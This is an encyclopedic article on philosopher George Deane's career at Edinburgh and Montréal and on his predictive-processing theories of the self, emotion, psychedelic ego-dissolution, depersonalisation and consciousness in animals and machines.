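# George Deane: career and work on predictive processing and machine consciousness

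## Training in Edinburgh, the post in Montréal and the main collaborators

George Deane is a philosopher of mind who writes about consciousness and the sense of self. He took his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh, in a group led by the philosopher Andy Clark. By 2023 he belonged to the philosophy department of the Université de Montréal, where a team of philosophers and computer scientists was studying whether an AI system could be conscious. His work starts from predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. He first argued that our sense of being a self comes from how the brain models its control over outcomes that matter for survival, and later that consciousness has much the same source.

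Much of Deane's work came out of the Edinburgh and Montréal groups. He wrote some papers alone, some with two or three colleagues, and one with nineteen. A position that twenty people are willing to sign is likely to be more cautious than what any one of them believes, so it helps to know who co-wrote each paper.

### The concepts behind the work

Deane studies phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be that system. Philosophers find it hard to define the term much further, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), a report Deane co-authored, explains it with examples. Hearing birdsong, feeling an itch and picturing a loved one's face are conscious experiences. The brain's control of hormone release and its storage of a childhood address you are not thinking about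 are not. Some unconscious processing is quite sophisticated. In masking experiments, researchers flash an image and follow it so quickly with another that people do not experience the first, yet the first can still speed up their next response. A theory of how the brain processes information therefore does not necessarily explain experience.

Predictive processing is a theory of the first sort, with roots in Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century work on perception. It addresses the problem that one object can produce endless different patterns on the retina, depending on angle and light, while quite different objects can produce nearly the same pattern. The theory proposes that the brain uses a generative model, an internal model of what causes its sensory input, to predict that input.

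*The Shape of Subjectivity*, Deane's doctoral thesis (2021), gives the example of an ambiguous shape that looks like a hairdryer in a bathroom and like a drill in a workshop. The generative model includes what a person has learnt about bathrooms, so in a bathroom the brain favours the hairdryer before it has examined the object, and predicts matching details such as a wide nozzle. If the eyes pick up a thin steel bit instead, the mismatch between prediction and signal is the prediction error. The model has many levels, and the higher ones predict activity in the lower ones. The error travels upwards until a better hypothesis accounts for it, such as that someone has left a drill by the sink. On this view, what the person sees is the set of hypotheses that leaves the least error across all the levels.

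The brain weights each signal or prediction by its precision, meaning its estimated reliability, and this weighting determines how much influence an error has. In the mathematical models, precision is the inverse of variance, so a signal that varies little gets more weight. In good light, the brain trusts the glint of steel and the person sees a drill, but in near darkness it gives the same glint little weight and the person goes on seeing a hairdryer. Deane relies heavily on this concept in his papers. His account of psychedelic drugs, for instance, is based on the idea that the brain gives too much weight to errors it would normally play down.

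Active inference extends the theory to action. The brain can remove a mismatch by changing its prediction, or the animal can act to make the prediction come true. Picking the object up and turning it round is a simple case of acting to settle an uncertainty. Deane is most interested in cases that concern the body. An animal in effect predicts that it will be warm and fed, and evidence hardly changes these predictions. A hungry person looks for food instead of revising the expectation of being fed. Hunger also changes what stands out to them, so the smell of fresh bread, which they might have walked past an hour earlier, now gets their attention.

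Active inference is based on the free energy principle, which Deane takes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Living things resist disorder by staying within the narrow range of states in which their kind can survive. Leaving that range counts as "surprise", a technical term for how improbable a sensory input is under the creature's model. A creature cannot calculate its surprise directly, but it can limit it by reducing free energy, a quantity that is never lower than surprise.

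None of this is settled neuroscience. In the opening chapter of the thesis, Deane and three co-authors assume that some version of the theory has merit and refer the reader to a separate review of the evidence. Deane also thinks that the standard version may explain why the brain settles on a hairdryer, but not why there is a subject to experience one. He proposed to fill this gap with the body and action, which active inference brings into the theory.

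### Edinburgh, 2017 to 2021

The earliest dated record of Deane's career is from January 2017, when Clark, in *Expecting Ourselves*, announced a four-year project at Edinburgh and named Deane and Kathryn Nave as its two doctoral students. The others on the team were the psychologist David Carmel and a postdoctoral fellow, Sam Wilkinson. What Deane studied before then is unclear, since he mentions no earlier degree in the front matter of his thesis.

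The project, XSPECT for short, had an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council. According to Aarhus University's notice *Andreas Roepstorff involved in ERC Advanced Grant, hosted by University of Edinburgh*, the grant was 1.4 million euros over 48 months. The project seems to have overrun, since its final reporting period on *Expecting Ourselves*, a page in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, ends on 30 September 2021, nine months after the planned close.

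According to its official CORDIS record, XSPECT had three strands. The first covered prediction, movement and experience. The second covered interoceptive prediction, the brain's predictions about the inner state of the body. The third covered agency, selfhood and how people's predictions about themselves grow richer in the company of others. Deane's thesis draws mostly on the second and third strands, and his central idea connects them by explaining selfhood in terms of the regulation of the body.

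There was also a series of experiments on prediction and conscious awareness, which Carmel led and Nave helped design. Deane's thesis consists of philosophical argument and models described in words, which rely on other people's data and mathematics. It has no experimental chapter.

Deane signed the thesis's declaration of authorship on 19 February 2021. The title page is also dated 2021, though one online index of philosophy dates the thesis to 2022. Clark was the main supervisor, and Mark Sprevak, another Edinburgh philosopher, became the second supervisor late in the doctorate. Every chapter had been published as an article or submitted to a journal, so the thesis explains the mechanics of active inference several times. The format also required Deane to state who did what, which helps readers tell whose ideas these are.

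| Chapter and subject | Authors | Division of the work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview of predictive processing | Nave, Deane, Miller, Clark | Equal shares | *Wiley Interdisciplinary Reviews: Cognitive Science*, 2020 |
| 2. Emotion | Wilkinson, Deane, Nave, Clark | Equal shares | Chapter in *The Value of Emotions for Knowledge*, 2019 |
| 3. Psychedelic drugs and loss of self | Deane | Deane alone | *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, 2020 |
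| 4. Depersonalisation and meditation | Deane, Miller, Wilkinson | Mainly Deane and Miller; Wilkinson contributed and revised | *Frontiers in Psychology*, 2020 |
| 5. Consciousness and self-models | Deane | Deane alone | *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, 2021, after revision |
| 6. Action and conscious experience | Nave, Deane, Miller, Clark | All four conceived and wrote it | *Review of Philosophy and Psychology*, 2022 |

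Deane wrote chapters 3 and 5 of the thesis alone, and they contain its main argument. In chapter 3 he introduced the allostatic control model, his account of the sense of self as an inference that one controls outcomes relevant to survival. In chapter 5 he turned that account into a theory of consciousness. The joint chapters mostly set out the framework or apply and extend the model. Deane did not originate the general picture in chapters 1 and 2, which Clark's group and many others already shared.

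Mark Miller, a philosopher who was also on the XSPECT team, was Deane's closest collaborator on the model. By the time the material of chapter 4 was published in *Losing Ourselves* (Deane, Miller and Wilkinson, 2020), Miller was at the University of Sussex and Wilkinson was at Exeter. The Commission's record also lists a Brighton address for the grant's host institution. *Consciousness in active inference* (Deane, 2021) still listed an Edinburgh address for Deane in September 2021.

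Nave, the other doctoral student on the same grant, co-wrote three of the papers in the table with Deane but came to raise one of the sharper doubts about the foundations of his account. Deane's account needs active inference to capture what it is for a creature to keep itself alive. Nave finished her doctorate in 2022 with a thesis subtitled "why living systems can't survive on prediction error minimization alone", and has since described her research as, in part, a critique of the idea that organisms are machines.

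### Montréal

Deane began writing about machines before he moved to Montréal. His thesis ends by discussing consciousness in artificial systems as future work. On 4 August 2022 the journal *Artificial Life* published *Machines That Feel and Think*, in which Deane (2022) argued that feelings help an animal pick out the goals it has the best chance of reaching. He concluded that a machine with general intelligence of the animal kind would probably need some analogue of feelings. This claim is about intelligence and does not by itself imply that such a machine would be conscious.

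Meanwhile the philosophy department in Montréal was hiring. University of Montreal's *Postdoctoral Research Fellow, Digital Minds Project*, an advertisement of December 2021, offered one two-year post from September 2022 for research on artificial consciousness. Three parties were behind the project:

- Jonathan Simon, a philosopher of mind in the department, who would direct the post;
- Yoshua Bengio's group at Mila, the Quebec AI institute;
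- the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom headed.

The department preferred people who knew current machine-learning architectures, so that they could work with Bengio's group, and people who knew the moral and policy questions, with Bostrom's group in mind. Candidates had to have earned their doctorate less than five years earlier. Simon came to the subject from mainstream analytic philosophy of mind. He took his doctorate at New York University in 2012, and his advisers included David Chalmers and Ned Block. Block's work is the standard reference for the term "phenomenal consciousness".

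The money came at least partly from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, which filed the subject under potential risks from advanced AI. It recommended CAN$266,200 for the Université de Montréal to support postdocs, students, publications and workshops on AI consciousness and "moral patienthood", that is, whether a being's interests count morally for its own sake. It also recommended a companion grant of CAN$295,900 for Mila to work on the same questions with the same partners, for a total of CAN$562,100.

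Deane probably filled the advertised post, but the evidence is circumstantial. The dates and his profile fit. In the 2023 report, Butlin and colleagues place him in the Montréal philosophy department and thank Open Philanthropy for a grant that supported Bengio, Deane, Simon and Axel Constant, a researcher with posts at Sussex and Montréal. But they do not say which of the two grants this was or what title Deane held. Either grant could have paid for more than one postdoc, so he may have held a different position funded by the same grant.

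Deane's first known work with the group is a paper from early 2023 on why experience seems richer than anything we can put into words. His co-authors were Xu Ji, Eric Elmoznino, Constant, Guillaume Dumas, Guillaume Lajoie, Simon and Bengio. Several of these new colleagues are machine-learning researchers, and none of them is among Clark, Miller, Nave and Wilkinson, his co-authors on the Edinburgh papers. The paper was circulating as a preprint by that spring, when *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023) cited it, and it was published in *Neuroscience of Consciousness* the following year.

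The August 2023 report on AI consciousness involved an even wider group of nineteen authors, six of whom gave a Montréal affiliation. Bostrom had proposed the report to its two lead authors, Patrick Butlin and Robert Long. Deane wrote the first draft of a short section on the risk of seeing consciousness in AI systems that lack it. Like the others, he also took part in the workshops and commented on drafts.

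He kept up his older interests. Oxford Talks, the university's events listing, includes a talk by "Dr George Deane (University of Montreal)" on the mechanisms of mental illness and well-being, scheduled for 10 October 2023 at a centre for the study of human flourishing. The organisers cancelled the talk. The entry is the last dated record that ties him to Montréal, and it is not clear where he has worked since. A two-year post that began in September 2022 would have ended in 2024.

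Later papers do not settle the matter. PhilPeople's online list of publications from the *Université de Montréal Department of Philosophy* includes the 2024 paper and a 2025 article on indicators of consciousness in AI, both co-authored by Deane, but Simon's authorship would be enough for them to be listed. *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026) continues the indicator work without Deane, but this is weak evidence, since eleven of his nineteen co-authors on the 2025 article are also absent.

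## The sense of self as a model of bodily control

Deane's theory of the self builds on a theory of emotion. William James and Carl Lange held that an emotion is the perception of a change in the body, so people feel afraid because they sense their hearts racing. In the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's predictive version of this idea, the brain uses context to guess the causes of signals from inside the body, so the same racing heart can amount to fear in one setting and anger in another. *Getting Warmer* (2019), by Wilkinson, Deane, Nave and Clark, is the emotion chapter of Deane's thesis. It also treats emotions as models that the brain constructs, then turns to valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling.

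Valence, or how good or bad a feeling is, is harder to explain. A good guess about the cause of a racing heart may distinguish fear from anger, but it does not explain why fear feels bad. Deane and colleagues raise this problem in *Losing Ourselves* and draw on their earlier work to answer it. They argue that emotions help to steer action, and that valence reflects how well the creature is coping. Their theory of the self largely tries to explain what coping consists of.

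### From bodily signals to a sense of control

Reflexes such as sweating help keep an animal within the range of states it can survive, but they can't supply water, which the animal has to look for before it is badly dehydrated. This kind of regulation, in which the brain acts before a need becomes pressing, is called allostasis.

The allostatic control model has two components, motivation (what the animal wants) and agentive control (what it can do). Motivation starts with the body, where a feeling such as hunger registers the gap between the present state and the preferred one. Active inference treats preferences as expectations, which raises a puzzle, because an animal that often goes hungry should learn to expect hunger. Deane (2020), in *Dissolving the self*, borrows an evolutionary answer from the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman. Ancestors who were often in bad states left fewer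 offspring, so animals have evolved a built-in belief that such states are improbable. By eating, drinking and keeping warm, a creature keeps producing evidence that it exists as the kind of creature it is, which the philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls self-evidencing. People also learn expectations that bear less directly on survival, such as the expectation of belonging to a social group.

Agentive control depends on predicting the effects of actions over more than one timescale. Someone who sends an email expects it to leave the screen at once, and expects the recipient to know the news when they next meet. Deane follows Friston in calling this ability to predict into the future "temporal thickness". It allows trade-offs between now and later, as when a dieter turns down chocolate cake or a hiker runs on a twisted ankle to escape a bear.

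To select an action, the brain has to assume that it can bring about the result, and it tests this assumption against what happens. If an arm movement looks and feels as predicted, the brain attributes the movement to itself, while a large mismatch suggests an outside cause. Small successes support larger expectations, so being able to take a step supports the expectation of being able to walk some distance. A general estimate of how far one can bring about the outcomes one needs sits at the top of this hierarchy. Deane's central claim is that the feeling of being a self arises from this estimate. He means a minimal self, the background sense of being someone who perceives and acts, which is distinct from the story people tell about their own lives.

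Because the top-level estimate is so general, it is fairly stable. In an example from Deane and colleagues, people can play the violin badly without losing confidence in their ability to live a good life. Local failures still produce feelings, however. The brain compares how fast it is reducing error with how fast it expected to. Slower progress than expected feels frustrating, and faster progress feels hopeful or satisfying. A beginner who is improving faster than expected may therefore feel better than an expert who is stuck, even though the beginner makes far more mistakes. Frustration also lowers the player's confidence in the current plan, which makes switching to an easier piece more likely.

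### Choosing between two actions

Expected free energy gives each possible action a score, and the agent favours the lowest. The usual formula for an action *a* is:

G(*a*) = −E[ln P(*o*)] − E[information gain]

Here *o* is an outcome, and E is the average over the outcomes the agent expects from the action. P(*o*) is the probability that the agent's preferences assign to the outcome, so an unwelcome outcome has a low P(*o*) and makes the first term large. Information gain measures how much seeing the outcome would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world. Deane and colleagues call the two parts pragmatic and epistemic value, and describe them without giving the formula.

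In this example with invented numbers, a hungry animal can return to a familiar berry bush or try an unexplored valley. Its preferences give a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to staying hungry, so being fed contributes −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and staying hungry contributes −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The animal already knows that the bush has food 60% of the time, so another visit would teach it nothing. The valley is either rich, with guaranteed food, or barren, with none, and the animal thinks the two are equally likely. One visit would reveal which it is, giving an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69.

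| Action | Chance of food | Preference term | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bush | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| New valley | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The animal should explore, although the bush offers better odds of a meal. But suppose it is starving, and its preferences now give staying hungry a probability of only 0.0001. The bush then scores 3.68 and the valley 3.91, so the animal goes back to the bush.

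How firmly the animal acts on the score depends on its confidence in its own assessment of what its actions will achieve. This confidence is called precision and written γ, and in the standard mathematics the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(−γG). With the scores in the table and γ set at 5, the animal picks the valley 91% of the time. With γ at 0.1, it picks the valley only 51% of the time, although nothing about the bush or the valley has changed.

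Deane and colleagues propose that the inference that sets this confidence may be the computational basis of the sense of self. On their account, the creature experiences rises and falls in confidence as good and bad feelings. The best support they have for the mechanism is a 2019 simulation by Casper Hesp and colleagues, in which an artificial agent tracks confidence in its own model of action. They describe it as a proof of principle. The simulation shows that a system could do the calculation, but not that the calculation gives anyone a sense of self. For evidence of that, Deane turns to cases in which the sense of self is missing.

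### Psychedelic ego-dissolution

Ego-dissolution is the temporary loss of the sense of being a self, or of the boundary between oneself and the world. It happens most reliably at high doses of the classic psychedelics, such as LSD, psilocybin and DMT. Deane starts from a model by Robin Carhart-Harris and Friston, in which these drugs act on a serotonin receptor and "relax" the brain's high-level expectations, lowering their precision. He restates this as a rise in the learning rate, which is the share of each prediction error that goes into the next prediction. In the simplest case, the learning rate is the signal's precision divided by the sum of the signal's and the expectation's precisions. If the signal has a precision of 1 and the expectation has a precision of 9, the rate is 0.1. If the expectation's precision drops to 1, the rate rises to 0.5, and the brain revises its model substantially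 with every small change in input. Deane thinks this explains why objects seem to change size and shape on these drugs.

Deane argues that this account also explains why the sense of self disappears. High-level expectations cover long stretches of time. When they lose their influence, the model no longer extends far into the future, and neither does the person's estimate of what they can bring about.

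A second failure, in sensory attenuation, makes this worse. The brain normally predicts the effects of its own movements and turns down the resulting signals, which is one reason it is hard to tickle oneself. When expectations are weak, this fails, and the brain attributes the unexpected signals from the person's own actions to something outside. The same may happen with thoughts, since some users describe watching their own mental activity as if it belonged to somebody else. Users also tend to lose the sense of their body's boundaries before they lose their life story. Deane takes this as a hint that errors build up from below until the higher levels can no longer contain them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the drugs act on the top levels first.

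His evidence comes from other people's experiments on perception. Most people see edges that are not there in a Kanizsa triangle because the brain fills them in, and psilocybin reduces this effect. When each eye sees a different image, people normally see the two images alternate, but on psilocybin they switch more slowly and more often see a blend. LSD weakens the brain's response to an odd tone in a regular sequence. These results fit the idea that psychedelics weaken the influence of expectations on perception. However, they are only indirect evidence about the self, because none of the experiments tests whether the people whose expectations weaken most are also the ones who lose their sense of self.

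The experiments also do not clearly settle how the drugs work. The neuroscientist Philip Corlett and his colleagues have proposed that psychedelics leave expectations intact and make sensory signals noisier. Deane points out that his account is compatible with either mechanism, because a high learning rate can come from a weak expectation or a strong signal. He presents this as an advantage, but it also means that evidence for a high learning rate cannot be used to tell the two mechanisms apart. The weakened response to odd tones does seem easier to explain if the expectation itself is weaker.

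Deane also explains why losing all control can be blissful. He argues that failure only hurts someone who still expects to succeed. In full ego-dissolution, the person no longer feels the pull of long-term goals, so there is nothing to fall short of. The frightening cases tend to involve partial dissolution, because the dose is too low or the person resists. These people still firmly expect to control the experience and are terrified when they find they cannot. This would explain why therapists advise people to let go. To test the explanation, researchers would need to measure resistance before the drug takes effect. Otherwise they could too easily infer the resistance from the bad trip it is meant to explain.

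In the best-known predictive account before Deane's, *Self unbound* (2017), the philosophers Chris Letheby and Philip Gerrans treat the self as a model that binds information together according to its relevance to oneself. People remember words about themselves better than other words and recognise their own faces faster, which Letheby and Gerrans take as evidence of binding. They argue that the boundaries of the self weaken when psychedelics disrupt this binding. They also drew on brain imaging, including a finding that psilocybin reduces activity in the default mode network, a set of regions associated with thinking about oneself. Their account is compatible with Deane's focus on control, since a creature that controls its body needs to know which information concerns it. Deane's addition is most useful in explaining the difference between ecstasy and panic, which depends on whether the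 person is still trying to be in control.

### Depersonalisation and meditation

In depersonalisation disorder, people feel detached from themselves, their bodies and often their surroundings. The writer Gracie Lofthouse has described sitting on a train at fifteen and feeling that her memories and emotions belonged to someone else. The state can last moments or years and often accompanies depression, anxiety and trauma.

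Deane and colleagues explain it as a growing loss of confidence. Normally, when one plan fails, a person switches to another. Someone under torture has no plan that helps, and cannot stop wanting the pain to end. They lose confidence in one plan after another, then in their ability to find a better one, until they learn that nothing they do will make a difference. Deane and colleagues describe a gridlock in which the only way left to reduce the suffering is to shut down the process that generates the feelings. This also shuts down the sense of self, which depends on the same process. Without confidence in any course of action, the person feels no pull to respond to anything around them, much as the animal with a γ of 0.1 hardly cares which way it goes. This could be why people with the disorder often describe the world as flat.

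Two earlier accounts also start from disturbed bodily feeling. Anil Seth, Keisuke Suzuki and Hugo Critchley proposed in 2012 that a person feels present when the brain successfully predicts the body's internal signals, and that imprecise predictions undermine this feeling. Gerrans suggested in 2019 that the brain expects an emotional reaction, finds none, and infers from its absence that the self is not there. Deane and colleagues accept much of both accounts but object that neither explains why the state is so unpleasant, when some meditators seek out and enjoy a loss of self.

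Their own answer leaves it unclear why depersonalisation is distressing if the brain has successfully turned down its feelings to escape distress. The shutdown may be incomplete, or people may be upset by what they have lost, but the second explanation comes close to the after-the-fact judgement that the authors wanted to avoid. The debate has continued without Deane. In *I overthink—Therefore I am not* (2022), Ciaunica, Seth and colleagues, including Friston and Hesp, gave another active inference account, covering altered agency as well as altered selfhood.

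Deane and his co-authors focus on meditation that involves holding attention on one object, such as the breath. A meditator who notices an itch but does not scratch it finds that it passes, and the urge to be rid of it weakens. With repetition, the meditator learns to adjust how much weight a goal gets, which the person trapped in pain could not do. The meditator therefore grows more confident of being able to handle whatever comes, and the authors suggest that this explains the peace long-term meditators report. They cite an application to smoking, in which people learn to watch a craving rise and fade instead of lighting a cigarette.

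Control falls in depersonalisation and rises in meditation. If the sense of self is an inference about control, meditation should strengthen it. To explain why it does not, Deane and colleagues use the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's idea of transparency. An experience is "transparent" when a person cannot see that the brain has constructed it, so a pain, for example, simply seems real and seems to be theirs. Meditators see urges come and go without having produced them, and gradually stop identifying with them. The feelings remain but no longer seem to belong to a fixed owner. They connect this with the Buddhist teaching that there is no permanent self.

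This is plausible, but it means that control alone does not explain the loss of self in meditation. The explanation also needs identification, or taking a feeling to be one's own. In *Selfing without a self*, Prest, Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues (2026) say that computational accounts of selfhood in general leave this dimension out. Flow raises a similar difficulty, because musicians or climbers absorbed in a task may forget themselves just when they are most in control. Parvizi-Wayne and Sandved-Smith offer a separate active inference account of flow in *Forgetting ourselves in flow*.

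Like *Dissolving the self*, *Losing Ourselves* is a theoretical paper, and its evidence is mainly first-person reports, clinical descriptions, Buddhist texts and earlier studies. Its theory leads to one practical warning. Someone who meditates on an overwhelming trauma while practising inaction may recreate the conditions for depersonalisation, because they are deliberately doing nothing about something unbearable. The psychologist Willoughby Britton has collected reports of people harmed by meditation, so the warning is worth taking seriously even if the proposed mechanism is wrong.

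### Later work on mental illness and well-being

Deane had already drawn some clinical conclusions from the psychedelic work. The theory predicts lasting distress in a person who holds a rigid long-term goal and keeps failing to reach it. Depression may involve an equally rigid belief that one's actions make no difference. If a drug loosened such beliefs, new experience could revise them. More speculatively, he suggested that the same loosening might help with chronic pain and phantom limb pain.

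His cancelled talk of October 2023 was to take up this theme. Oxford Talks gives its full title as "The computational unconscious: canalization and the mechanisms of psychopathology and subjective well-being". Canalization here means that a way of thinking or behaving becomes entrenched. Carhart-Harris, Chandaria and colleagues (2023), in *Canalization and plasticity in psychopathology*, used the term for a general theory of mental illness, in which people under stress come to hold some beliefs too firmly. Deane was not one of the fourteen authors, but his earlier paper had relied on Carhart-Harris's previous version of the idea.

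The other half of the title appears in *Computational spirits* (2026), a paper on the beings that people report meeting on psychedelics. It describes a "computational unconscious" model, probably Deane's or closely related to his talk, which gives a predictive account of repression. In this model, when an experience clashes badly with someone's beliefs, the error may distress them so much that they can no longer act effectively. The brain can prevent this by giving the old belief more weight and steering attention away from the evidence. This protects the person's ability to cope for the time being but leaves the mistaken belief in place.

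Deane's former colleagues have moved in a similar direction. In *Digital Being*, White, Clark and Miller (2024) define living well as managing uncertainty effectively over time, and argue that this requires an accurate model of the world. Researchers outside the Edinburgh group have also linked feeling to control. *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* (2026) treats well-being as a feeling that indicates how effectively an organism regulates itself, which is very close to what Deane and his co-authors said about affect in 2020.

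Experiments on these clinical ideas are harder to find than theories. One is listed in *Publications* by M3CS, a Monash University centre that studies consciousness and contemplative practice. In 2024 Fisher and colleagues used computational models of rats' behaviour and found that psilocybin increased "optimistic engagement" over time. This is roughly what one would expect if the drug weakens a belief that effort is useless, but other explanations also fit, and rats cannot report whether they lost their sense of self.

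## From a theory of the self to a theory of consciousness

The allostatic control model explains why people feel like selves and how that feeling can disappear, but not why they feel anything at all. In *Consciousness in active inference*, the published version of his fifth thesis chapter, Deane argued that the process behind the sense of self is also the source of conscious experience.

### The argument

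Predictive processing can explain why someone sees a drill in a workshop and a hairdryer in a bathroom. But a camera with good software could also pick the most likely hypothesis, and few people would conclude that it had an experience. Adding action to the theory does not solve the problem. Researchers have used the free energy principle to describe bacteria, plants and even natural selection, so if minimising free energy were enough for consciousness, almost everything alive would have it. Deane accepts that choosing the action with the lowest expected free energy does not by itself produce experience.

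He thinks experience comes from a further estimate of how far the system can trust its own model of what its actions will achieve. This is the confidence written γ in the berry bush example. He calls the estimate subjective valuation when a system makes it at many levels at once. A gardener tipping a watering can expects water to reach the soil now and the plant to look healthier in a month, with some degree of confidence in each. The valuation is "subjective" partly because it can be wrong, since people often overrate or underrate what they can do.

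Deane next has to explain why any of this should feel like something. For a system of this kind, a sensation reveals something about the world and also bears on how well the system can expect to cope. Deane says the system has to answer the question "What does this mean for precision on my action model?" He thinks this connection to the system's own ability to cope is what makes a sensation matter to someone, and so why there is a subject at all.

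Deane argues that the estimate people constantly make of their own control affects everything else they experience, because it helps to set the precision of every other signal. This answers a possible objection that the estimate is just one more thing people are conscious of, like the colour of the sky. He cites studies in which patients who knew they were getting a painkiller felt considerably more relief than patients who got it without knowing. In another experiment, people who heard false feedback that their hearts were racing were more likely to see something neutral as fearful.

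These results are good evidence that expectations and bodily signals change experience, but the claim that experience consists of valuation is much stronger. In his thesis Deane calls the self-model the "lens" of perception, but a self-model could shape everything a person perceives without constituting the experience. To show that valuation constitutes experience, he needs a case in which the other features of experience disappear and valuation remains. He thinks high doses of psychedelics provide one.

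If the argument works, consciousness is fundamentally affective, because Deane had already explained pleasant and unpleasant feelings as changes in this same confidence. Feelings would also put hunger, a sore ankle and next week's deadline on a common scale, so that the brain can weigh them against each other. The neuroscientist Mark Solms reached a similar view, partly from evidence that children born without most of their cortex still show signs of consciousness.

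Deane is less sure whether there could be experience with no feeling in it. He discusses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that tracking objects and telling good from bad may be separate aspects of experience. Some spiders have complex perception but show little sign of varied motivation, and some gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs, may be the other way round. In the thesis's conclusion, Deane says he cannot rule out perception-like consciousness without affect. In the paper, he adds that even this kind would be minimally affective, since every movement starts with the brain predicting that the body is in a preferred state. This seems to stretch the meaning of "affective" a long way, because a preferred arm position is a preference only in the technical sense, and reaching it need not feel good.

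### Which animals and machines are conscious

Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and Michael Herzog had argued that a theory of consciousness should identify which systems other than awake humans are conscious, and that predictive processing could not do this. Deane responds by looking for signs of a deep self-model in how animals handle the effects of their own movements.

Every animal that moves has to solve what biologists call the reafference problem. The eye responds the same way whether the world moves or the eye does, so the nervous system has to tell the two apart. Sensory attenuation does this by cancelling the effects that the animal predicts from its own movements. Deane borrows a distinction between a simple form of this mechanism, which only blocks a signal that would otherwise set off an unwanted reflex, and a complex form, which contributes to planning and to a picture of the world.

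The nematode worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has only the simple form. When hungry, it moves more and searches at random, whereas hungry rodents, ants and bees return to places where they have found food. Deane concludes that the worm is probably not conscious. Bats look like better candidates, because they compare each call with its echo to work out the size, speed and position of objects. So do young songbirds, which keep adjusting their song until it matches a tutor's.

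This answers the demand for a criterion, and biologists can check it. But Deane's marker mainly tracks perception and movement, while in his theory feeling is the essential part. A snail with a rich sense of good and bad but poor control of its movements would fail his test and still be conscious on his theory. An animal could also use complex attenuation without experiencing it. Human brains, for example, keep track of most eye movements without people noticing. Deane seems about right to call the section a preliminary sketch and the mechanisms "promising hallmarks".

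The paper's examples are all animals. Deane turns to machines in the last two pages of his thesis, where he says there seems to be no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have an allostatic control model. He describes a humanoid robot, built by Claudia Lang and colleagues in 2018, that learned to predict what its camera would see when it moved its arm. Cancelling the predicted image of the arm made the robot better at seeing objects the arm was hiding. A 2016 system similarly cancelled the noise of its motors, and did so better when the movements were its own.

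One could describe these robots as telling self from other, and the researchers who built the first one thought it had captured a core part of the sense of agency. Deane groups them with the worm because they have only the simple form of attenuation, which he thinks is unlikely to yield a self-model. On his account, a machine would have to use predictions about its own actions to plan well ahead. It would also need preferences of its own and a running estimate of how well it could satisfy them, and this estimate would have to change what it noticed and did.

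He expects that a machine would have to build up these motivations and abilities gradually, as children do, rather than have engineers install them all at once. He recalls Alan Turing's suggestion that it might be easier to educate a "child" machine than to program an adult mind. One project he cites simulated a human foetus, with a cortex, a spinal circuit and a body of muscles and bones. Spontaneous movements in the simulated womb helped the cortex learn a map of the body, and later helped it combine sight with touch.

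Deane's verdict covers a few robots from the 2010s, and he does not discuss language models in these pages. The more lasting part is the question he leaves open at the end, whether a system needs a body or only some way for its actions to affect what it senses next. A virtual body might be enough, and so might an estimate of the system's own "fitness" that guided its choices. He also imagines an agent that cares only about understanding the world better, and leaves open whether it would have experiences.

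Deane relies on the simulated agent of Hesp and colleagues for the mechanism. That agent already estimates confidence in its own model of action, yet few people would call it conscious, and Deane does not address this problem. He could reply that its model is too shallow, but he does not say how many levels or how long a horizon would be enough.

### Experience without a self

The other objection comes from the psychedelic reports that Deane had already tried to explain. People describe vivid experiences with no self in them, especially on 5-MeO-DMT, a fast-acting relative of DMT. "There was no me. There was no ego," one user wrote. If consciousness depends on modelling oneself, such experiences should be impossible. Letheby and another philosopher, Raphaël Millière, both used these cases to argue that self-consciousness is common in experience but not necessary for it.

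Deane does not dispute the reports, but he argues that valuation continues after the feeling of being an agent has gone. People in this state still feel ecstasy or terror, so something must still be registering how things are going. He had already attributed the bliss to long-term goals losing their influence, and he now also attributes it to the brain giving sensory signals so much weight that everything seems full of information. Aldous Huxley, for example, found endless significance in the folds of his trousers while on mescaline.

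Deane says that whether this surviving valuation is a form of self-consciousness depends on the definition. If any estimate of how things are going for the system counts, the drug state is only partly selfless. If self-consciousness means representing oneself *as* oneself, the state may be totally selfless, but then the objection doesn't apply to his theory, which never required self-consciousness of that kind.

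This defence of the claim that consciousness is valuation can be tested against evidence, because it implies that no experience is entirely without feeling. The evidence for that is mixed. Deane quotes one person who said that in ego-dissolution "sensory input was not translated into needs, feelings, or acting". He uses the remark to show that goals no longer motivated the person, but taken literally it describes perception without feeling. Ecstatic trips are also an easy case for a theory based on feeling. Calm, neutral states would be a harder test, but Deane concentrates on drugs, although he notes that some advanced meditators report total selflessness.

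The reply is weaker as a defence of the deep self-model. In *Dissolving the self*, Deane attributed ego-dissolution partly to the brain's model no longer reaching far into the future. If people are still vividly conscious in that state, depth cannot be what makes them conscious, and a fairly shallow valuation must be enough. But the worm failed his test because it lacked depth. Deane could say that the drugged brain keeps the machinery for deep valuation even while it works badly, or that depth gives experience its structure while consciousness itself depends on something simpler. The second answer fits his closing remarks better, but he would then have to reconsider whether the worm is conscious.

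### Perception as readiness to act

In his 2022 paper with Nave, Miller and Clark, Deane approached consciousness through perception. The version in his thesis draws on DF, a patient whose brain damage left her unable to recognise shapes by sight. When asked, she could post a letter through a slot, turning it correctly. But she could not show the slot's width with her hands, or match the letter's angle to the slot without posting it. She also did not post it on her own initiative. Dave Ward, Tom Roberts and Clark had concluded in an earlier paper that she had lost her grasp of what she could do next. They called the range of available actions an "action space", and held that to see something consciously is to know, without working it out, how one is placed within that space.

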